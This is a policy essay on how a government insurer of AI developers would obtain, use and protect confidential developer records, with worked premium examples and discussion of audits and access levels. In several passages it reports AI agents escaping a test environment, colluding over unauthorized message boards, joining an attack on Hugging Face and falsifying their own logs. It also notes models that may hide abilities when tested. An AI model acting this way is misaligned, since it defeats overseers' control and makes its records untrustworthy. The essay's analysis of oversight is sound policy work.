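# Protecting confidential AI developer information held by a public insurance underwriter

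## Public AI insurance and the information problem

Public AI insurance is a proposed arrangement in which a government promises to pay for AI disasters too costly for the companies that cause them and for private insurers. Governments have made similar promises, called backstops, for other dangers. The US Congress created one for nuclear accidents in 1957, with the Price-Anderson Act, and another for terrorism in 2002, after the attacks of September 11. Britain set one up in 1993, after IRA bombings drove commercial reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) out of the market for terrorism cover. Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) attributes all three backstops to the risk of losses that could strike many policyholders at once, which private insurers would take on only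 if a government took the largest part.

A government that insured AI developers would have to choose which ones to cover, on what terms and at what price. To choose well, the body making those decisions, the public underwriter, would need information beyond what developers publish, including how a developer trains its models, what its own tests found and what has gone wrong so far. The developer file is all the non-public material that an underwriter holds or inspects about one company. Developers guard this material closely, partly because rivals could copy it and partly because people suing them could use it.

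### How a layered backstop works

The government's money is the top layer of what insurers call a tower. The developer first pays part of any loss itself, which is called the retention. Private insurance, a pool funded by the whole industry, or one layered on the other pays next, and the government pays only what is left.

The AI proposals repeatedly cite the Price-Anderson Act as a precedent. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear power companies together cover about $13 billion more, and the government backs both layers. The companies fund their layer through retrospective assessments, which they pay after an accident.

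CSIS credits Trout and colleagues with a sketch for AI that has roughly $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But in the text of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the $500 million figure is for the nuclear scheme, and "low tens of billions" describes the size of catastrophe that would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. Trout and colleagues label the proportions of their own AI tower illustrative.

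As an illustration, suppose a statute adopted these numbers and set the pool at $20 billion. A developer whose model caused $300 million of damage would pay all of it. If the damage were $5 billion, the developer would pay the first $500 million and the pool would pay the other $4.5 billion. If it were $60 billion, the developer would still pay $500 million, apart from its share of the pool. The pool would pay its full $20 billion, and taxpayers would owe the remaining $39.5 billion.

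The working paper *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a different arrangement of layers. Compulsory private liability insurance comes first, an industry pool covers smaller, recurring losses, and federal reinsurance covers only extreme ones.

The case for a government layer rests mostly on the risk of correlated losses. Fire insurance works because warehouses seldom burn down by the thousand at once. But three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a single defect could produce claims from thousands of unrelated firms in the same week. Trout and colleagues treat losses above about $50 billion as nearly uninsurable by private markets. Current coverage is far smaller. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*,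 a reprinted Wall Street Journal story, a spokesman for the reinsurer Munich Re gives $50 million as the upper limit of its policy for model errors.

CSIS acknowledges that the nuclear comparison has limits. About a hundred American reactors operate at known sites under one regulator, while AI models run inside millions of business processes. An AI statute would therefore have to define which model failures count, how large the combined loss must be and which official certifies it. That official would probably need the developer's logs to decide, so the government would still need inside information after it had set the premium.

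### Why the underwriter has to see inside

Underwriting means evaluating a risk, deciding whether to accept it, and setting the price and terms. An AI underwriter might test whether an outsider can trick a coding agent into deleting a customer's database, and raise the premium or refuse cover if the trick works.

In older lines of insurance, much of this work relies on past claims. That method works poorly for frontier AI, partly because there are only a few developers. Trout and colleagues also note that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, so last year's losses come from systems that few people still use.

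An underwriter that can't examine developers' internal information can't match each developer's premium to its risk. The break-even premium for the government's layer is the yearly probability of a disaster multiplied by what the government would then pay. Suppose two developers could each cause a disaster costing the government $40 billion. The careful developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year, and the developer that skimps on testing has a 1 in 100 chance. Their break-even premiums are $40 million and $400 million. An underwriter that can't tell them apart charges both the average, $220 million.

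The careful developer declines because the price is more than five times its expected cost. The riskier one accepts immediately, so the government collects $220 million a year for cover with an expected cost of $400 million. This is adverse selection, in which the customers who most want cover at a given price are the ones for whom the price is too low.

Waiting to correct the price based on claims would not help much, because both developers would probably go ten years without a disaster. The chance is about 90 percent for the riskier developer and about 99 percent for the careful one.

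Congress could make coverage compulsory, which would keep the careful developer in the scheme. Total premiums would then match total expected costs of $440 million, but the riskier developer would still pay $180 million too little each year and the careful one would make up the difference.

Compulsion also does not address moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk once someone else bears the consequences. A developer with a backstop might cut two months of safety testing before a release because its own share of the losses from a catastrophe is capped at the retention. Similarly, if the riskier developer above could halve its chance of disaster with $50 million of safety work, that work would save the government an expected $200 million a year. But if the underwriter cannot observe the work, the developer gets no discount on its premium. The developer still has some incentive to do the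 work, since it has its retention and reputation to protect, but that incentive is much smaller than the harm at stake.

How much the information problem matters depends on the program's design. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism insurance program a pure subsidy and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard, whereas Price-Anderson has earned the government modest net revenue. A larger retention would help with AI too, but the underwriter would still need to distinguish riskier developers from safer ones.

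Inspection can at best give the underwriter the developer's own knowledge, which doesn't include the true probability of a catastrophe. Outsiders currently know far less than developers do. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that restricted model releases and worn-out public benchmarks leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". CSIS also recounts a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff of insurance against hacking, a market that grew large while its insurers competed on price and asked shallow questions about security. This suggests that market growth alone doesn't give insurers detailed knowledge of their customers.

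Trout and colleagues argue that the government is exposed even if it stays out of AI insurance, because no government can credibly refuse relief after a national disaster. If they are right, the choice is between an explicit promise and an implicit one that nobody pays for. An explicit promise at least lets the government ask for something in return, and access to the developer file is an obvious request.

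### The policy debate in autumn 2026

As of mid-October 2026, an AI backstop appears to exist only in proposals. The closest official step may be China's March 2026 guidelines, which call for a national risk-reserve system to support insurance in priority technologies, including AI.

The most developed recent American proposal is the one Allen published at CSIS in September, with funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI systems. He wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents, because without loss data Congress would be guessing at the size of each layer. Allen argues that if private insurers turn out to cope, the backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out. But a guarantee that never pays out can still make developers less careful, and the underwriter would have to inspect them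 in the meantime.

The optimists he has in mind are the insurance law scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026), who predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that fears about insurability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing liability policies already cover many AI claims without mentioning AI, and they expect dedicated AI policies to grow as cyber insurance did. Their argument is persuasive for ordinary claims but weaker for the highest layers of coverage. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States, and one $50 billion AI catastrophe would be about three times that size. Private insurance could therefore grow in the lower layers and still leave a gap in coverage for catastrophes.

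Anthropic raises that possibility in the registration statement for its planned share offering. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, it warns that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies write such warnings to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so this is weak evidence about the market's capacity, but it does show that a leading developer considers the gap worth disclosing.

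Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee in mid-September that the government should not exempt AI labs from liability, as FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports. He argued that developers who are liable for what they build will build more safely.

An exemption removes the victim's claim, so the developer owes nothing and the victim may go unpaid, whereas a backstop leaves the claim in place and changes who funds the payment above a certain amount. Bessent's remarks therefore don't show what he would think of a backstop, although his argument about incentives applies to one in a weaker form, for the reasons given under moral hazard. A statute could also combine the two by capping what a developer owes at the top of the tower.

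Much of the momentum in Washington is toward more liability for AI developers. Senator Josh Hawley announced plans on September 30 for a bill that would make companies liable for recklessly designed agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that a House Democrat circulated a draft a week later that would make it easier to sue developers. The competing proposals in Congress are unlikely to advance soon, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. If they did, developers would have more reason to want insurance and to withhold damaging records from an insurer.

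### Four ways a shared secret can hurt its owner

Some of the developer file would be trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A training method that competitors have not worked out could qualify. Other parts, such as a frank account of an accident, might be of little use to a competitor but very useful to a plaintiff. A developer that hands over the file faces four risks.

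The first is a public-records request. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone, including a developer's rivals, can ask a US federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Private insurers have no such duty, so this risk comes with having a public underwriter.

Litigation is the second route to disclosure. Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a process called discovery. Privilege is a legal right to keep a communication or record out of discovery and out of evidence. It protects, for example, a client's confidential request for legal advice. Showing a privileged document to an outsider can end the protection, and a government underwriter may count as an outsider. Trout and colleagues describe firms that already bury accident investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of their own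 negligence, which deprives the underwriter of the records it most needs. CSIS proposes that Congress shield reports of severe incidents from both discovery and FOIA.

The file can also leak through theft or carelessness. A government office that held the files of several leading developers would attract spies and criminals, and its networks may not be secure enough to keep them out. Trout and colleagues quote the head of the National Security Agency telling senators that Anthropic's Mythos model, in a demonstration, broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Incident reports also need protection when they reveal software flaws. CSIS argues that incident reports need fewer safeguards than reports of software flaws, since attackers gain nothing from learning that a chatbot invented a medical code, and this is true of routine errors. But in the July 2026 break-in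 at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them. A full report of that incident, leaked before anyone had repaired the flaw, would have shown others how to exploit it.

Finally, someone with lawful access may use the file for another purpose. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on October 9 the White House's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. An enforcement agency that could read the underwriter's file would not have to wait for a developer to disclose an incident. Insurers can also use information against the company that provided it. David Sacks, a task force member, has suggested that an internally reported safety problem could in some circumstances justify refusing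 cover to a company's directors.

Disclosure to competitors is a particular worry where the industry insures itself. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes an insurer that frontier developers would own jointly and that would peer review their incidents. Competitors could then study each other's failures. A government scheme would also face this problem, since the few people able to judge a frontier model tend to work for the companies that build them, and an adviser who reads one developer's file may join its competitor within months.

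## Deciding what the underwriter needs to see

Each record a developer hands over could leak, turn up in a lawsuit or reach a competitor, so a public underwriter should know what it would do with every item it requests. To make decisions about cover, it has to estimate how likely a severe loss is, how large it could be, how many users it would affect at once, and whether the developer's precautions work.

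No public AI backstop exists, so there is no application form to copy. The closest guides are private insurers' practices and the few outside reviews that developers have allowed.

### The four estimates

To judge how likely a severe loss is, the underwriter would probably start with the developer's internal evaluations. These include tests of whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a pathogen, and of whether it cheats when it can't complete a task honestly.

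The underwriter would need to see more than the headline results, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) illustrates. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that lead to catastrophe. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed thought the model could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. An underwriter who saw only the final count would not know that five employees had changed their answers.

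Training details matter mainly because they show how much a new model differs from the last one. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR learned privately how the scale and training had changed, and concluded that the changes might be too large for the older model's behavior to offer strong assurance about the newer one. An insurer faces the same problem whenever it uses a customer's past to predict that customer's future, so it would want to know roughly how much computing power the developer used and which training methods were new.

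Incident and near-miss records would partly make up for the shortage of claims. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has counted 44 cases of agents from large AI companies defying their users' wishes, escaping from test environments or fabricating results. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers had seen the models involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. An underwriter that read a near-miss log in June might have noticed this early sign, but it would have had to pick it out from other entries that led to nothing.

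The size of a loss depends mostly on who uses a model and what they allow it to do. An agent that can move a bank's money could cause more damage than the same agent drafting emails. The underwriter would also need to see the liability terms in the developer's contracts. CSIS observes that AI vendors cap their liability, which leaves business customers with the rest of the loss. If the backstop covered only what the developer owes, a low cap would reduce what the government pays but not the damage.

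Some of this work requires no confidential information. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the global cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion, and that of major computer failures such as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at tens of billions. These figures give an underwriter a rough idea of what an AI failure that spread through business software might cost.

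Correlation between losses can matter more than the likelihood or size of any single loss. Suppose 5,000 businesses use a model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of losing $10 million because of it. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If the failures are independent, about five businesses suffer one in a typical year, and a developer with a $500 million retention pays for all of them. But if a single defect causes every business to fail at once, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $50 billion loss, and no loss otherwise. With a $20 billion industry pool above the retention, taxpayers would owe $29.5 billion of that loss.

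To tell these cases apart, the underwriter needs to know how many customers run the same version of a model, whether updates reach all of them on the same day and how quickly the developer can withdraw one. It should be skeptical of any claim that separate copies of a model will fail independently. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents in the Hugging Face incident from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated and about 700 joined the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues.

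The underwriter would have the most trouble judging whether the developer's precautions work. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) distinguishes how much of a risky activity a customer does, such as how many miles they drive, from how carefully they do it. He notes that care is often harder for insurers to assess. Deployment data measure an AI developer's activity, while safeguard designs, security tests and release decisions show how carefully it operates.

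An underwriter could base insurance terms directly on some of these records. For example, METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10 percent coverage to nearly 100 percent. The underwriter could offer a discount for that change or make it a condition of insurance.

### Summary, inspection or copy

The least intrusive way for the underwriter to learn from a record is to have the developer summarize it. The underwriter's staff could instead read the record or run tests under supervision, perhaps in a secure room at the developer's offices, and leave with only their notes. The underwriter could also keep a copy.

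A summary is enough when the underwriter can check it against something else. Supervised inspection suits records that mix a few facts relevant to the price with many that would help a rival or an attacker. A copy makes sense when the underwriter will need the record again, most obviously to settle a claim. For example, the underwriter should keep a copy of the developer's application, because if the developer lied about its safeguards, the underwriter would have to prove what the developer said.

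Applied to a frontier developer, these rules suggest roughly the following inventory.

| Record | What it helps estimate | How secret it is | Access that would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and changes in training methods | Likelihood | Very: rivals could copy the methods | Summary, with inspection of sample logs |
| Sources of training data | Likelihood of dangerous knowledge; copyright losses | High: valuable to rivals and to plaintiffs | List of source types, with inspection of samples |
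| Internal evaluations | Likelihood | Mixed: some results are public, but others describe dangerous abilities | Copy of the results; inspection of the raw outputs |
| Safeguard designs and security tests | Whether controls work | Very: attackers could use them | Inspection; copy of pass rates and repair dates only |
| Deployment data | Size and correlation | High: includes customers' business | Regular copy of totals by industry, version and type of use |
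| Release decisions and internal objections | Whether controls work | Moderate commercially, but damaging in court | Inspection of a sample that the underwriter picks |
| Incident and near-miss records | All four | Mixed: dangerous until the developer repairs the flaw, and damaging in court | Inspection at first; copy after the repair |
| Model weights | Little that testing would not show | Extreme | None; tests on the developer's computers |
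| Full training code | Little beyond a few specific facts | Extreme | None; written answers and inspection of relevant parts |

The underwriter has a strong case for keeping incident records, because a pattern may become visible only across several years and several developers. But developers will probably want legal protection for these records before they let the underwriter keep copies.

To price coverage, the underwriter probably doesn't need the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The underwriter would learn very little from the weights alone. It wants to know how the model behaves, and it can find out by running the model on the developer's computers, first with the safeguards on and then with them off. Trout points out that stress-testing a live AI system is cheap, unlike stress-testing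 a nuclear plant.

A reasonable argument for deeper access is that a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual or hide an ability, and researchers can sometimes detect this by examining its internal workings or training it further. METR recommended further training to learn how well models can hide their reasoning. According to The Decoder, it also wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models and analyze training data.

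But the developer could run such experiments itself while an outside expert chose the tests and watched, so the underwriter would have the results without the weights. The underwriter would still need evidence that the tested model was the one customers use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures of models for this purpose.

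The full training code is even less useful for pricing, although a few facts about training could matter, such as whether it rewards a model for seeking power. Anthropic scanned its training environments for such incentives. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 percent of them, and that a basic human review suggested these were no more worrying than the rest. This account and the results of other scans led METR to downgrade a significant concern to a minor one. An underwriter could probably rely on a similar account, provided it could inspect a few environments that it chose itself.

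### What outside reviewers have seen

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report took about three weeks. On February 11, 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted copy, which the team discussed with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and in comments on the document. Anthropic also shared a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. For an earlier review, METR (2025) had also interviewed key employees.

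Anthropic removed five passages from the public version, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for the fifth. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. METR otherwise accepted the redactions because it judged that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk.

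Under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review and veto its publication. In the end, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed between the two models. METR wants to eliminate the general veto in future reviews. A public underwriter would have less need to publish its findings, but it could not let a developer veto its assessment of the risk.

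The redacted information had little influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic's answers to METR's questions seem to have mattered more, since they settled some objections and softened others. In its answers, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model's true performance was probably lower than it had reported. This disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

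Reviewers also remember what they have read. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the same five passages and written answers among its evidence, although that review concerns a different Anthropic report. Any rule that restricts an underwriter's file to one purpose would have to account for reviewers carrying information from one review to another.

Outsiders saw far more raw material in the Hugging Face investigation. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026 and wrote a joint report. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

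The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. It also limited the public version to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

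They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the origins of the behavior in training and the planned repairs. An underwriter deciding whether to renew OpenAI's cover would want to know about all four excluded topics.

The investigation also shows how much depends on who selects the documents. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, most of which it appears to have found by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators traced a random sample of the agents' messages and warned that most of the relevant activity seemed to be missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then used a simple search rule, similar to one the investigators had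 proposed, to assemble a set that captured slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' message-board activity. The investigators learned only at that stage that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, and they found such falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts.

According to OpenAI, the transcripts were unredacted, so a less careful reader could have mistaken the first set for full disclosure. An underwriter should therefore write its own search rule and test the results with random samples. It should also ask where the developer stores its logs and whether the models can alter them.

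The investigators also had trouble reading the material. They left most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and they expected that they had missed some errors. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. An underwriter depends less on a developer's goodwill if it can refuse cover.

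### Four levels of access

Brundage, of the auditing research institute AVERI, and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that can be used to compare such arrangements. Each level adds to the access given at the previous one.

| Level | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For weeks or a few months: the model through its ordinary interface, with some safeguards off; limited documents and interviews | Abilities that only sophisticated testing reveals; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
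| 2 | For months: samples of training and testing logs, computing records, safety documents, release decisions and past incidents | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | For years: all models in full, training data, internal safety messages and continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
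| 4 | Continuously: tamper-evident records, several independent teams and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

By these definitions, METR's review of the Anthropic report was probably closest to the first level, although unredacted safety documents belong to the second. The Hugging Face investigators had roughly second-level access to a single incident, but for six days instead of months.

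The second level seems best suited to pricing. It can reveal negligence, selective reporting of favorable tests and gaps between a developer's policies and its practice, all of which moral hazard would tend to produce. It can't reliably expose a developer that sets out to deceive the underwriter. A statute could deter such deception by letting the government pay the victims and then recover the money from a developer that had lied, if the developer was still solvent.

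Brundage and colleagues also recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought it would be feasible by mid-2026 with enough investment, and the third level possibly by early 2027. The third level includes the weights because it is meant to rule out most concealment. A safety regulator might be justified in accepting that danger, but it is harder to justify for setting a premium.

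The proposal was co-written by employees of METR and of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, both of which could gain work from wider auditing. It describes its cost figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

### What a fuller file is worth

Suppose the government's layer for one developer would pay $10 billion after a catastrophe, and the annual chance of a catastrophe is either 0.1 percent or 1 percent. The expected loss is either $10 million or $100 million a year. An underwriter that considers both probabilities equally likely, and has no other information, expects to lose $55 million a year.

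Now suppose the underwriter reads the whole developer file and reaches a verdict that is right 90 percent of the time. If the verdict is "risky," there is a 90 percent chance that the expected loss is $100 million and a 10 percent chance that it is $10 million, which averages $91 million. If the verdict is "careful," the average is $19 million. If redactions reduce the accuracy to 60 percent, the averages move closer together, to $64 million and $46 million.

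The redactions damage the developer's incentives even more. With the 90 percent assessment, allowing for occasional wrong verdicts, a risky developer would pay $83.8 million a year on average and a careful one $26.2 million. Becoming careful would therefore save $57.6 million a year. With the 60 percent assessment, it would save $3.6 million, so reducing accuracy by a third cuts the financial reward for safety by about 94 percent.

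A more accurate premium partly just moves money between developers and taxpayers. The assessment reduces harm or waste only if it changes what somebody does. For instance, the underwriter might be able to require $30 million a year of safety work that would make a risky developer careful but do nothing for one that was already careful. Without an assessment, it should require the work from every developer, because an even chance of saving $90 million gives an expected saving of $45 million, which is $15 million more than the work costs.

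The 60 percent assessment would not change this decision, because even after a verdict of "careful," there would be a 40 percent chance of saving $90 million, and the expected saving of $36 million would still exceed the cost. The 90 percent assessment would let the underwriter exempt developers judged careful, for whom the work would save only $9 million on average. The expected gain would rise by $10.5 million a year to $25.5 million, and that increase is probably larger than the cost of an audit at any of the four levels.

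The example assumes that there are only two possible levels of risk, that a catastrophe always uses up the whole layer, that the assessment is equally accurate for risky and careful developers, and that the underwriter knows how accurate its verdicts are. Both accuracy figures are invented, and redactions may matter much less than the example suggests. Anthropic's five redacted passages barely affected METR's conclusions, whereas OpenAI's first set of transcripts was unredacted but still omitted most of the relevant activity.

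### Whether more access would improve prices

It is unclear whether anyone could assess a frontier developer with 90 percent accuracy, however many documents they read. People draw different lessons from cyber insurance, the usual comparison. Brundage and colleagues argue that the early market struggled until standardized security assessments supplied enough data. CSIS says the market matured over about 20 years without ever developing a way to verify customers' security.

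Trout's account partly reconciles the two. Cyber insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires that customers filled in themselves, and only recently began scanning customers' systems continuously. They also came to agree on several precautions worth requiring, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Despite their difficulties with pricing, insurers have kept total claims well under control relative to premiums. Trout attributes this to their use of crude indicators such as a company's size and industry.

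Cyber insurers have therefore made money without knowing much about each customer. Trout argues that crude prices would restrain AI developers too, because a premium that rises with deployment discourages excessive activity even if it doesn't reflect how careful the developer is. An underwriter that accepted this argument could ask for little more than deployment data.

However, crude prices work better for cyber insurers than they would for a public AI backstop. A cyber insurer's overcharges and undercharges can offset each other across thousands of policies. The backstop might cover five developers, with no claims expected for decades. In the $10 billion example, ten years without a catastrophe would lower the underwriter's estimate only from $55 million to about $53 million, so the underwriter would learn more from even the 60 percent assessment.

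Because there are so few claims, the assessment is also hard to check. A developer with a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe would have one every 100 years on average. An underwriter that believed its verdicts were 90 percent accurate could be wrong about that for decades without finding out. Additional documents might increase its confidence but not its accuracy.

The record of nuclear insurers is somewhat encouraging, because they made a reasonable estimate of risk with very little loss data. According to Trout, insurers in the 1970s estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time put the figure at once in 20,000 years, a risk 50 times lower, which makes the comparison awkward for a public underwriter. Nuclear insurers do inspect plants, but Trout does not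 show that inspections explain their success, and reactors change much more slowly than AI models. Trout also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though he completed the research before he joined.

A public underwriter could test whether access to more of a developer's records improves its pricing. It could price each developer twice, first from public information and deployment data and then from the full file, and compare both prices with the incidents and near misses of the following years. Near misses may be an imperfect guide to catastrophes, but they happen often enough to make the comparison possible within a few years. If the second price predicted incidents and near misses no better than the first, the underwriter would have good reason to stop collecting the most sensitive records.

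## Securing access as a condition of cover

A public underwriter could ask a developer for its records, refuse cover without them, or legally compel the developer to produce them. These routes differ mainly in what happens when a developer refuses, leaves something out or lies.

### Three routes to the file

Voluntary submission gives the underwriter the least power. A developer that refuses loses at most some goodwill, and the underwriter usually has no remedy for an omission. Knowingly telling a federal agency something false and material is a crime, but keeping quiet is generally a crime only for someone with a legal duty to speak. A developer could therefore submit ten favorable test results, leave out an unfavorable one, and probably commit no offense as long as it didn't claim the set was complete.

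People report voluntarily when they benefit from it. CSIS points to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year in return for anonymity and some protection from enforcement. An AI version could show how often a type of failure happens across the industry. But the underwriter can't price one developer's cover without knowing which reports came from that developer. CSIS expects some firms never to volunteer their severe incidents, and wants a statute to address those incidents. Whether a company submitted a record voluntarily or because it had to can also affect how the record is treated under FOIA.

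An underwriter can, however, charge developers more for withholding information. Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that insurers would charge more where a model's risk is ambiguous, so developers could lower their premiums by making their systems easier to evaluate.

Suppose three developers have break-even premiums of $40 million, $200 million and $400 million a year. The underwriter knows the three figures but not which developer each belongs to, and it charges every developer that keeps its file closed the average for that group. If all three keep their files closed, each pays about $213 million. The safest developer would rather open its file and pay $40 million. That raises the average for the other two to $300 million, so the middle one opens its file as well and pays $200 million. Only the riskiest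 keeps its file closed, and it pays $400 million, the same as if it had opened it.

This depends on how well the underwriter protects what it receives. If each developer expects disclosure to cost it $150 million a year in lost secrets and lawsuits, the safest one still discloses, because its total cost would be $190 million, compared with $213 million if it stayed silent. The middle developer stays silent, because its total cost would be $350 million with disclosure and $300 million without. The underwriter then charges the two silent developers the same price, although one is twice as risky as the other. If better protection cut the cost of disclosure to $50 million, the middle developer would disclose too.

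The underwriter could instead make disclosure a condition of cover, as some private insurers already do. According to CSIS, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company covers only customers certified against a standard called AIUC-1, and outside evaluators check those customers every quarter.

Omissions are harder to deal with. In most American states, someone applying for ordinary insurance must answer the insurer's questions truthfully but, short of fraud, need not volunteer anything else. Marine insurance traditionally requires the applicant to disclose every fact that would matter to the insurer, even if the insurer didn't ask. The marine rule seems better suited to frontier AI, because an underwriter may not know enough to ask the right question. A statute could adopt it and extend it through the life of the policy. Weil suggests annual policies, with a fresh assessment after a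 major change such as a new training run or the public release of a model's weights.

If an applicant misstates something material, a private insurer can usually rescind the policy, treating it as if it had never existed. After an AI catastrophe, rescission would leave the victims unpaid, so a backstop should withdraw cover only in response to problems that come to light before a loss. For example, a developer that withheld an incident log might get 30 days to produce it, then face a higher retention, and finally lose cover for future incidents.

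The threat of cancellation works only on a developer that needs the cover. A developer that expects the government to compensate its victims has less reason to buy it. Weil would make liability insurance compulsory for frontier developers, as it already is for drivers and nuclear operators. If the backstop were compulsory too, disclosure would in effect be compulsory, because a developer that refused would have to stop the insured activity.

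Congress could also compel disclosure whether or not a developer wanted cover. It could require developers to report information and fine those that don't, or let the underwriter issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for records or testimony. If a developer ignores an agency's subpoena, the agency normally has to ask a court to enforce it. The court checks that the agency has the authority, that the demand is reasonably specific and that the records are relevant. The Constitution sets further limits. A developer that defies the court's order risks penalties for contempt.

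Subpoenas seem better suited to investigating a suspected lie or a disputed claim than to setting an annual premium. They can compel a developer to hand over existing records but not to run a missing test, and a court fight could last longer than the model is in use. The agency must also know roughly what to ask for, so a developer that hides a document's existence may avoid a subpoena for it, although it risks prosecution if investigators find out.

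### When only the safer developers accept

An underwriter that asks no questions attracts the riskiest developers. A strict disclosure condition can instead keep out developers with something to hide, while careful developers accept it.

Suppose three careful developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of causing a disaster that costs the government's layer $40 billion, and two riskier developers each have a 1 in 100 chance. The expected loss is $120 million a year for the three careful developers together and $800 million a year for the other two. If only the careful developers join, the program will look healthy, because $120 million in annual premiums will cover its expected costs and it will probably go decades without a claim. But 87 percent of the expected loss will be outside the program. If the government would pay the victims of an uninsured developer anyway, taxpayers bear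 that $800 million expected annual loss and collect no premium for it.

The industry pool becomes weaker too. Five developers sharing a $20 billion pool equally would each owe up to $4 billion after a catastrophe. With three, each would owe up to about $6.7 billion, which might persuade another to leave. The underwriter would also lose the near-miss records of the developers that left, and those developers probably have the most near misses.

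A developer that stays out of the program may be dangerous, or it may just have a valuable training method to protect. The underwriter can't tell which from the refusal alone. This is a good reason to require every frontier developer to report a small amount of information, such as severe incidents and deployment totals, and to make fuller disclosure a condition of cover. The underwriter could then at least estimate how much risk remained outside the program.

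### How existing public schemes obtain information

Four American programs show how governments have combined these routes. None of them was designed for AI.

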